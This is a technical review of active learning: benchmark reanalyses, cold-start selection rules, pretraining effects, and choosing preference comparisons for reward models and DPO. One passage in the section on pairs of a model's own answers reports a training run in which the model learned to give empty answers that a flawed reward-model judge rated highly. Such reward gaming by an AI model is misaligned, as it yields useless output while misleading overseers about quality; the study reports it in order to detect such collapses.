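A 2021 benchmark then favoured a more complicated rule, so Lu, Li and Lin (2023) reran its experiments in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*. They found that the earlier study had not shuffled the data for its random baseline. In their own runs on 26 two-class data sets, uncertainty sampling had the highest average accuracy of 17 rules on 18 of the data sets. Ten of the rules were not significantly better than random sampling.

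The gains were small. With the best rule for each table, which a user could not know in advance, average accuracy improved by a median of about 0.9 percentage points and by at most 3.0. These averages understate the early benefit because Lu and colleagues continued each run until they had revealed every label in the pool, when all rules have the same training set.

Lu and colleagues also used the test labels to search for a near-optimal order of queries. On a data set of heart patients, querying in this order gave an average accuracy of 89.3 percent, compared with 81.6 for uncertainty sampling and 80.5 for random sampling. A rule used in practice can't use the test labels, so 89.3 percent is too high a target, but the result suggests that much better choices exist than current rules find.

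Gonsior and colleagues suspect that studies disagree because researchers fix most of the settings in each study arbitrarily. They ran over 4.6 million combinations of 92 data sets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes, three kinds of model, and different starting labels and test sets, which took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. They report that the choice of software package has a surprisingly strong effect on a rule's results, even when the rule has the same name in each package.

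### Reusing the labels with another model

A labelled data set often stays in use after the model that chose its examples has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues therefore had one model choose which examples to label and trained a different model on them. They used four sets of short texts, three kinds of model and three selection rules.

Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9 percent of cases when the model that chose the examples also learned from them, but in only 37.5 percent when a different model did the learning. The largest drop was on customer reviews. With a fifth of the pool labelled, a convolutional network was 74.1 percent accurate after training on randomly chosen reviews, but only 65.2 percent accurate after training on reviews chosen by a committee of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

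Choosing the rule in hindsight also makes active learning look better. At least one rule beat random sampling in 75 percent of the combinations of model, data set and number of labels. But a user has to pick a rule in advance, so the 60.9 percent figure is more relevant.

Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with mismatched models. The 2021 benchmark had used logistic regression to choose the queries but a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, to make the final predictions. The examples for which the first model's predictions were uncertain were often not the ones for which the second's were. On one table with a curved boundary, this mismatch lowered average accuracy to 80.5 percent, compared with 89.3 for random sampling. Using the same model for both worked better on 22 of the 26 tables.

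Reusing examples chosen by another model did less harm when the task was to mark names of people, places and organisations in sentences. Lowell and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model found with the share of its marked names that were correct. With a tenth of one pool labelled, a simple statistical model scored 73.8 when trained on randomly chosen sentences, 75.5 on sentences it had chosen itself and 75.4 on sentences chosen by a neural network. Perhaps a sentence full of unfamiliar names is informative for almost any model.

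### Examples that no model could learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning for models that answer questions about photographs. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four data sets, starting with 5 to 50 percent of the pool labelled. Almost none of these combinations did better than random sampling, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25 to 30 percent of the questions, this confidence started low and stayed low. Some required reading words in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others required outside knowledge or had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many things. In a random sample of 100 of these low-confidence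 questions from each of two data sets, every question belonged to a group of this kind. The researchers call these groups collective outliers.

Uncertainty sampling kept selecting these questions, and BALD selected them too. Core-set selection chose them because they looked different from the examples already labeled. Random sampling used only 25 to 30 percent of its labels on them.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Removing the hardest 25 percent gave a smaller advantage, and removing 10 percent a smaller one still. This confirms that the outliers were the cause, but it isn't a usable method, because finding them required all the labels. Which questions are outliers also depends on the model. A model that can read text in pictures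 would learn from the question about the car.

### Small and large budgets

Uncertainty sampling also does badly when there are very few labels. Researchers call this the cold-start problem and usually blame it on poor estimates of uncertainty. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) argues that even perfect estimates would not help, because a model with few labels should learn the easy cases first.

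Their argument assumes an easy region and a hard one, with a separate model for each. Suppose half of a lawyer's documents are emails and half are contracts, and her two models start with the same error. After m email labels, a fraction e^(−m/10) of the initial error on emails remains. After m contract labels, a fraction e^(−m/40) of the initial error on contracts remains. With five labels of each kind, one more email label reduces the error almost three times as much as one more contract label. With 50 of each, one more contract label reduces it more than ten times as much as one more email label, because little error on emails remains. If she labels equal numbers of each, contract labels become more useful than email labels at about 37 labels in total.

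Hacohen and colleagues proved that such a switch happens whenever the error falls fast enough, for example exponentially, and meets some technical conditions. Their experiments suggest that neural networks behave similarly, though they did not prove this.

TypiClust is a rule for choosing images to label when the budget is small. A network first learns to represent the images without any labels. TypiClust then sorts them into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next batch, so there are always enough clusters without a label to fill the batch. It picks the most typical image from each of the largest of these clusters, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

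A model trained on 10 labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, along with the unlabelled images, reached an average accuracy of 93.2 percent over three runs. This was an improvement of 39.4 percent over random selection. In tests that added one to ten labels per class in each round, the established rules did no better than random sampling. TypiClust also did better than choosing typical images without clustering or choosing random images from each cluster.

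Hacohen and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the cold-start problem, which is that models trained on few labels estimate their uncertainty poorly. They trained a network on every label in CIFAR-10, used it to measure how difficult each image was, and then trained new networks on the most difficult images. With few labels, these networks did even worse than those trained with ordinary uncertainty sampling, so better estimates of uncertainty would not have solved the problem.

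At large budgets, TypiClust did worse than other rules. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reports that the opposite rule, which selects the least typical images, beats random sampling at these budgets. The paper proposes SelectAL, a procedure that decides whether a budget counts as small or large by testing one rule of each kind against random selection. At each budget, SelectAL made the same decision with either of two different pairs of rules.

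Part of the cold-start problem may come from badly tuned models. Lüth and colleagues tuned theirs for each data set and began with as few as five labels per class. When they trained networks from scratch, only entropy sampling still had the problem. BADGE matched or beat random sampling at every budget they tried.

### Tuning and class balance

Lüth and colleagues identified five common faults in earlier studies. Most used a narrow range of data, one starting budget and one batch size. Many did not tune their models or compare active learning with cheaper ways of using unlabelled data.

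Tuning made a large difference. With 200 labels, the tuned network of Lüth and colleagues was about as accurate as the network in an earlier study with 1,000. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their random baseline was more accurate than the active learning methods in recent papers. Researchers who don't tune their networks can therefore credit a selection rule with gains that adjusting a few settings would have achieved. But tuning also requires labels. Lüth and colleagues used a validation set five times the size of the starting set of labels, so a project that begins with 50 labels would need 250 more.

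Lüth and colleagues tested five rules, including random sampling, on five sets of images. Two of the sets, of skin lesions and of vehicles on traffic cameras, were not used to develop the experiments. In these two sets and an altered version of CIFAR-10, some classes were much rarer than others, and active learning generally helped more on these three than on the balanced sets. Lüth and colleagues gave every class equal weight when they measured success, however rare it was. Improving on the rare classes would have made less difference if they had counted the share of all images classified correctly.

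Some selection rules can do worse than random sampling even when the classes are imbalanced. On the traffic images, entropy sampling did so with networks trained from scratch, and BALD did so with pretrained ones. Neither failure was predictable from the results on CIFAR. Lüth and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, so the smaller differences they found between rules are uncertain.

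### Pretrained models

Pretraining gives a model useful features before it is trained on any labels from the new task, so active learning could improve it less. Lüth and colleagues found that pretraining on unlabelled images improved accuracy in general and reduced the gain from active learning.

Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the two effects separately on three image data sets, running each experiment 20 times. For networks trained from scratch, active learning raised average accuracy over the learning curve by 1 to 4 percent compared with random sampling. Pretraining and data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the labelled images, raised it by up to 60 percent when the images to label were chosen at random. They also took less computation in most cases. Active learning required training 20 networks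 in succession on CIFAR-10 and 60 on CIFAR-100.

Werner and colleagues then combined the best pretraining and augmentation with each selection rule. Margin sampling, BADGE and a third method, Galaxy, still consistently beat random sampling, by almost the same amount, but core-set selection did not. Werner and colleagues recommend using pretraining and augmentation first, and active learning only to get the last few percentage points. In all three of their data sets the classes are equally common, so the 1 to 4 percent may understate the gain on data with rare classes.

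*Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) reports a much more favourable result from chemistry, for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The table shows errors at the end of the learning curve, averaged over three data sets.

| Model and choice of labels | Energy error (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
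| From scratch, random | 14.17 | 143.17 |
| Pretrained, random | 6.33 | 111.83 |
| Pretrained, best selection rule | 2.83 | 45.67 |

Choosing which examples to label reduced the energy error by about the same proportion as pretraining did, and it reduced the force error by much more. The most successful rules compared examples using the pretrained model's internal features. Labels in this field come from physical calculations and have almost no noise, which may partly explain the large gain.

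*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) used models to help design a seal for car windows. Active learning did better than random sampling on one measure of error and worse on another. With about 76,000 labels, it reached an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Random sampling was tried with up to 100,000 labels, and its best R² was 0.974, with 60,000. But the average absolute error was 0.063 for active learning and 0.050 for random sampling. R² depends on squared errors, so a model that avoids a few large errors can have a higher R² even if its typical error is bigger.

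Some tasks need far fewer labels because they don't require a model that predicts well everywhere. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, looked for the best row in a table, such as the fastest configuration of a program. Across 124 tasks, most from software engineering, a simple active learner got 85 to 95 percent of the way to the best known result with fewer than 100 labels. The learner can ignore most of the bad rows, whereas a lawyer's model has to classify every document.

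For large language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the same doubt about active selection of preference labels.

### When to expect a gain

Class balance is the most useful predictor of whether active learning will help, because a user can often estimate it before labelling much. A lawyer who expects 2 percent of her documents to be relevant has a better reason to try active learning than someone sorting equal numbers of cat and dog photos. The direct evidence from Lüth and colleagues covers only three imbalanced image sets, but random samples of any kind of data contain few examples of a rare class.

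The labeling budget matters more for choosing a selection rule than for deciding whether to use one. With fewer than about ten labels per class, it is safer to choose typical and varied examples, and uncertainty sampling becomes more attractive as labels accumulate. The point at which to switch depends on how hard the task is, so there is no general number for it.

The model used to choose which examples to label should also make the final predictions. If that model is likely to be replaced within a year or two, labelling randomly chosen examples may be better, at least for text classification. Pretraining and tuning should come first because they can produce larger gains than selection, although the chemistry results show that selection can still help afterwards.

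Pool quality is the hardest condition to judge in advance, but a random starting batch gives some indication of it. In Karamcheti and colleagues' pools, 100 random questions would have included 25 to 30 that the model could not learn. If the lawyer finds that many blank or ambiguous documents in her first batch, she should filter the pool before a model chooses from it.

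## Choosing preference labels for training language models

Developers often train language models on preferences between texts. For a medical model, a doctor might read a patient's question and two possible answers, then mark the better one. Her choice is a preference label, and the query consists of the prompt (here the patient's question) and the two answers. An active learning system can choose which prompts she sees, which answers she compares, or both.

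Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, but training can take many comparisons. Gleave and Irving calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

Developers use the labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict the experts' preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

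### The Bradley-Terry model

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every answer a hidden number called its reward. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the probability that an expert prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that the expert prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 percent if A's reward is higher by 3. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn differences in reward from comparisons, but not its absolute level.

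Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' labels as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the labels. If the reward model gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.31 when the doctor prefers A and 1.31 when she prefers B.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features φ, often several thousand numbers. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The difference in reward between two answers is then the weighted sum of the differences in their features. Training the last layer is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences, for which statisticians already have a theory of experimental design.

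In the basic model, all experts have the same rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so some systems also choose which annotators to ask.

### Fisher information in a comparison

For a single comparison, let z be the difference between the two answers' features and p the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first. The Fisher information about the last layer's weights is

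I = p(1 − p) × zzᵀ.

The first factor is largest when both outcomes are equally likely, and the second is largest when the answers are very different. With only one feature, these conditions conflict. The table shows the information for different values of z when the feature's weight is 1.

| Feature difference z | Chance that the expert prefers the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
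| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |

The information is highest when z is about 2.4, where the expert would choose the better answer 92 percent of the time. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose the pair in the first row, whose label gives no information about the weight because the answers have identical features.

When the reward depends on several features, two answers can differ greatly and still have nearly equal rewards. For example, one may be much more accurate and the other much clearer. The doctor's choice between them is then hard to predict, and it shows how she weighs accuracy against clarity.

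Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used this formula to choose batches of comparisons. Their D-optimal rule selects the batch whose total Fisher information has the largest determinant, and a second version also counts the information from earlier labels. To avoid trying every possible batch, they calculate how much a small change in each comparison's weight would alter the determinant for the whole pool, then take the comparisons with the largest effect. This shortcut scores each comparison separately, so a batch may contain near-duplicates.

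Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods, including random sampling, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and used each method to choose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000. They checked how well the reward model ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was. Over five runs, the two D-optimal versions performed better and varied less between runs than the other methods, which included uncertainty sampling, BatchBALD and choosing the comparisons with the largest predicted difference in reward.

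Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the D-optimal results further. Most methods also did better when they could compare answers to different prompts, uncertainty sampling most of all. But existing reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiments don't show how well the rules would work when human labellers disagree. Shen and colleagues chose the determinant partly because it can be used without specifying which answers the reward model will later score. As in the earlier two-group example, a rule that lacks this information can use up labels on kinds of answer that rarely occur.

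### A guarantee for ranking every pair

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to identify the better answer in every pair in the pool. A pair needs no more labels once its reward difference is clearly above or below zero, even if the estimate of that difference is still imprecise.

Suppose the estimated difference between the two answers in one pair is 3, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5, and the estimate for another pair is 0.2, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. A rule that queries the widest interval would choose the first pair, although its better answer is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the absolute value of the estimate from half the width of the interval. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule queries the second.

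Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save using an example with d unrelated kinds of pair. The true reward difference is 1 for all but one kind, where it is a small number ε. The widest-interval rule keeps selecting all the kinds about equally often until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops selecting the easy kinds, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 kinds and ε at 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, though they leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

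As ε shrinks, the greedy rule uses more and more of its labels on two answers that are almost equally good. Choosing the wrong one does little harm, but under Zhao and Jun's goal, that mistake counts as much as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one. They argue that a reward model should make fine distinctions between answers, not just find the best one. Whether that justifies the extra labels depends on how the reward model will be used.

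Their formal guarantee applies to a second, more complicated algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it ranks every pair correctly. The leading term in the number of labels is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

ρ* = min_λ max_z [ zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ*)² ].

Here λ is the share of labels each pair receives, H(λ) is the average Fisher information per label under those shares, and zᵀθ* is a pair's true reward difference. The fraction is the variance of the estimated difference divided by the square of the true difference, so it is large for pairs that are hard to separate. ρ* is its value for the hardest pair under the best allocation of labels.

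Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound for any algorithm that is equally reliable on every problem of this type. If no true reward difference exceeds B, ρ* is at most a fixed multiple of the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. The multiple is about 2.8 when B is 3 and 19 when B is 5, so this guarantee is weaker when the rewards in some pairs differ greatly.

The guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and no pair is an exact tie. Experts must also label the same pair many times and answer independently each time. At the end, the algorithm repeats all the queries from its main rounds, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for queries that depended on earlier answers.

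The numbers in the theorem are too large for practical use. With 15 features and 100 pairs, the initial phase alone would require more than three million labels. Zhao and Jun simulated a problem of this size with a simplified version that started with 75 labels. It settled more pairs than five other rules at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, but even 10,048 is about 100 labels per pair. Uncertainty sampling did worst because it kept querying the hard pairs, which were similar to one another, and learned little about the rest.

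Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on recorded human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They froze a language model with 2 billion parameters, trained only a final layer on top, and queried labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave more accurate reward models than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, a D-optimal rule and two other methods. The D-optimal rule did well at first but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

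The reward models trained with the greedy rule were also better at choosing the best of eight new answers, according to two larger reward models, though some confidence intervals for this advantage included zero. The recorded data have only one label per pair, so these results support the idea behind the rule but don't test the theorem.

### Ensembles that start from the same model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the first large experiments on active preference selection, which trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots rather than to produce language. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. An ensemble of reward models, each trained on a different resample of the labels, predicted which clip a person would prefer. The system asked people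 to compare the pairs for which these predictions had the highest variance.

Christiano and colleagues called the ensemble method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They thought a better rule would estimate the value of the information from each query, but left that to later work. Gleave and Irving report that the ensemble method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

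In other control tasks, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that starting the networks from different random weights was enough to make an ensemble diverse. Querying where the ensemble disagreed worked better than the alternatives they tried. They also warned that many benchmarks for training from recorded behaviour are poor tests of a reward model, because replacing all the true rewards with zeros or a constant gave similar and sometimes better results.

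Gleave and Irving tested three methods of choosing which comparisons to label, using a language model with 417 million parameters and 92,858 comparisons that people had made between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that scored best under the method being tested, until it had 4,096 labels. The methods were uncertainty sampling, variance within an ensemble, and a rule that picked one ensemble member at random and queried the comparison with the highest reward according to that member. Over five runs, none was significantly better than random sampling.

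Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because label noise varies between pairs of summaries. For some pairs, almost everyone agrees on the better summary, while for others people split evenly. A predicted probability near 50 percent was therefore often a sign of label noise, as with the lawyer's vague memos.

Querying where an ensemble disagrees should avoid this problem, but Gleave and Irving found that disagreement correlated only weakly with the ensemble's error. They trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities and compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs perfectly by error. Larger ensembles and larger language models raised it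 only modestly.

They suspect the ensemble members were too similar. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting weights of its last layer and in its resample of the labels. If the pretrained model cannot recognise a summary that reverses the meaning of a post, its copies probably cannot either. They will then agree on a wrong prediction, and the system will have no reason to query that example.

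The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer an 80 percent chance of winning, that answer won about 80 percent of the time. This calibration doesn't show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from noise or a lack of data.

Gleave and Irving conjecture that fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained version, but that this closeness also leaves the ensemble with little diversity. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model, for example with dropout. Shin and colleagues' results on control tasks fit this explanation, although those tasks differ from language in many other ways. Gleave and Irving also note that their system could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and that new pairs might have been more informative.

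### Pairs with a large quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chooses from many more pairs. Thirty language models from 12 families answer each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of small networks predicts each answer's reward and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks one pair per prompt to label, and the ensemble trains on the labels before the next batch.

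The labels came from another language model, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model so that they could compare many rules on a large scale, and did not present it as a full replacement for human judgment.

Three invented answers show how the rules differ. Answer A has a predicted reward of 2.0 ± 0.2, B has 1.8 ± 1.5, and C has −1.0 ± 0.3.

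| Pair | Predicted gap | Largest plausible gap | Range of plausible win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.26 |

The InfoMax rule picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, so it compares A with B. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules from Melikidze and colleagues, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, so it compares B with C.

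Two other rules draw random rewards consistent with the predictions. Double Thompson sampling makes two draws and takes the best answer from each, so it usually compares A with B. The second new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), takes the best answer from one draw and the worst from the other, so it usually compares A or B with C.

Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting labels to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters by DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on a single benchmark for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

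| Choice of pair | Answers labelled per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Large gap, by random draws (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
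| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |

For fine-tuning, a large quality gap mattered much more than uncertainty. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than a model fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. About half of the gain with DRTS came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of preferences between answers, but the average gain on the other three benchmarks was still 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

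The ranking was different for reward models. DeltaUCB was still the best, but the most uncertain pairs did better than random ones by 0.019, which is just within the noise. The reduction in labeling was also smaller, since the reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the full original data set. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward models than a large gap does. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random sampling on both measures. It found good answers, but comparing two good answers gave a weak training signal.

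The method in the first row of the table, which Melikidze and colleagues took from earlier work, pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It had the highest average gain in the fine-tuning test without using any labels, which raises doubts about how much the labels contributed.

A large predicted gap also makes the label easy to guess. If the reward model gives one answer a 98 percent chance of being preferred, the label is expected to provide only 0.14 bits of information. DPO then probably benefits mainly from training on a good answer and a bad one, and less from the expert's label.

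The Qwen method, however, did badly for reward models. It also lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best with both. Random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large data sets.

Saving these labels takes a lot of extra computation. With about 60,000 prompts, the 30 models have to write 1.8 million answers. The extra computation is easier to justify when doctors provide the labels than when a language model provides them cheaply.

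### Pairs of the model's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports much less favourable results. In its experiments, the model being trained writes all the answers, a judge model labels some pairs of them, and DPO updates the model before it writes more. The selection rule first picks the prompts to which the model's answers are least predictable. Among these, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

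The experiments covered four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: giving harmless answers, giving helpful answers and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

Random sampling had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and a lower one in the other 10. Many of the differences were small, and each average covers only three runs. With GPT-5 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter model, random sampling had a win rate of 55 percent and active selection 49 percent, so active selection did not improve on the starting model.

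Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra 172 seconds would matter little if a doctor were labeling the pairs, because a single comparison would take five minutes. A stronger objection to this rule is that it showed no consistent gain.

Selection did seem to prevent some training failures. In one run, the model's answers got shorter until they were all empty. Its win rate meanwhile rose above 70 percent, because the reward model used as the judge scored empty answers highly. The researchers also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect such collapses.

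For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to give harmless answers, random selection lowered this accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Active selection barely changed it. But the drops under random selection had standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 points over three runs, and a single collapsed run could produce the 9.6-point drop. On the instruction task, by contrast, a Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Active selection may make collapses rarer in some settings, but three runs per setting are too few to establish this.

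### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include a rule that favours large gaps in reward, so that preference alone cannot explain their different results. One likely cause is that thirty models of different sizes produce both very good and very bad answers, while a single model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

The number of answers and the spread of their rewards can greatly affect the available gaps. Suppose the rewards of 30 answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best and worst are then about 8 apart, and two random answers about 2.3 apart. If a single model writes four answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best and worst are only about 1 apart, and two random ones about 0.6. A perfect selection rule would therefore give a gap almost 6 points larger than a random choice would in the first case, but less than half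 a point larger in the second.

The larger pool may also help because some of its answers come from stronger models than the one being trained. DPO can then teach the 8-billion-parameter model to write more like a model four times its size. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the model learns only from its own answers, so even the better answer in a pair is one it could already write.

The two studies also estimate the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues predict them with a separate ensemble that learns from the labels. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the reward that DPO assigns to an answer y to a prompt x,

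r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π is the probability that the current model would give the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. When training begins the two models are identical, so every reward is zero and the rule has no information about which pairs have a large gap.

Later, the largest gaps are in pairs for which the model's probabilities have already changed the most. In DPO, a pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.05 when m is 3. So if the label agrees with the gap, the model has little left to learn from the pair that the rule picked. A separate ensemble doesn't have this problem, because it can predict a large gap for a pair that the language model hasn't yet learned from. This explanation follows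 from the formulas, but neither study tested it.

Choosing the most uncertain pairs may have failed in Melikidze and colleagues' study for yet another reason. Their ensemble consists of small networks on top of one shared, frozen language model, so its members may be too similar to estimate uncertainty well. Gleave and Irving suspected the same problem in their own ensemble. InfoMax depends heavily on these estimates, while DRTS and DeltaUCB also use the predicted rewards. A poor result for InfoMax is therefore weak evidence against choosing uncertain pairs when the estimates are better.

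The best pairs to label also depend on the training goal. A reward model has to judge many kinds of answer, including some that are nearly equal, so Fisher information favours pairs with moderate gaps between the answers. DPO needs examples of what to write and what to avoid, and a pair with an obvious winner can provide both. This may be why the most uncertain pairs were among the worst choices for fine-tuning but did no worse than random pairs for the reward model. Results for reward models, such as those of Shen and colleagues or Zhao and Jun, may therefore not carry over to language models trained by DPO.

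### Exploring uncertain answers

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They calculate how sharply the training loss rises when the weights of the reward model's last layer move away from their best values. This layer has only about 512 weights, so the calculation is fast. If the loss hardly rises in some direction, the labels have not determined the weights in that direction.

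The system first draws plausible rewards at random and takes the answer with the highest one. It then picks a second answer to compare with it. In exploration mode, it picks the answer for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. In exploitation mode, it favours other answers with high predicted rewards. A setting α mixes the two modes, from 0 for pure exploration to 1 for pure exploitation.

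They tested the method on a language model with 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the labels. After 1,400 labels, their reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over three runs, was 56.1 percent with random pairs and 59.7 percent with an equal mix of exploration and exploitation. This is a noticeable gain, since guessing gives 50 percent. But pure exploration reached 59.6 percent and pure exploitation 59.3 percent, so the amount of exploration made almost no difference.

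With 3,500 labels, pure exploitation had the best accuracy at 63.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for pure exploration and 54.9 percent for random pairs. Each figure is from a single run, and the random baseline was less accurate than with 1,400 labels, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

As in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, all the answers came from the model in training. But Cercola and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of the language model's answers, so both results can be right. The success of pure exploitation is harder to reconcile with the results of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that comparing two answers likely to be good produced a worse reward model than comparing random pairs. A very small model may write few answers good enough to make such comparisons difficult, which could explain the difference. These experiments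 don't show whether the gain would persist with a larger model or with human labels.

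## Studies of experts' time, errors and price

Most simulations count labels, but experts usually charge for their time. If active learning cuts the lawyer's labels by 40 percent, from 200 to 120, but each chosen document takes her 1.7 times as long (5.1 minutes instead of 3), her total time rises from 600 minutes to 612. In general, a rule that saves a share s of the labels stops saving time once a chosen label takes 1/(1 − s) times as long as a random one. That is 1.25 times for a saving of 20 percent and 2.5 times for a saving of 60 percent.

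Labeling mistakes can also cancel the saving. The lawyer needed about 65 labels to establish that most of a group of memos are relevant when the true share is 60 percent. If she mislabels one memo in ten, she will call only 58 percent of them relevant and need about 103 labels. If she mislabels one in five, she will call 56 percent relevant and need about 185. A rule for choosing memos that doubled her error rate from 10 to 20 percent would have to cut the number of labels by 44 percent to offset the added errors on this question.

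### Why chosen cases are slower and harder

One reason is the length of the chosen examples. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) simulated labelling texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, with the grammatical role of each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. Uncertainty sampling had 7.9 percent less error than random sampling when they measured labelling effort in clauses, but only 4.6 percent less when they measured it in morphemes, because uncertainty sampling tended to choose longer clauses.

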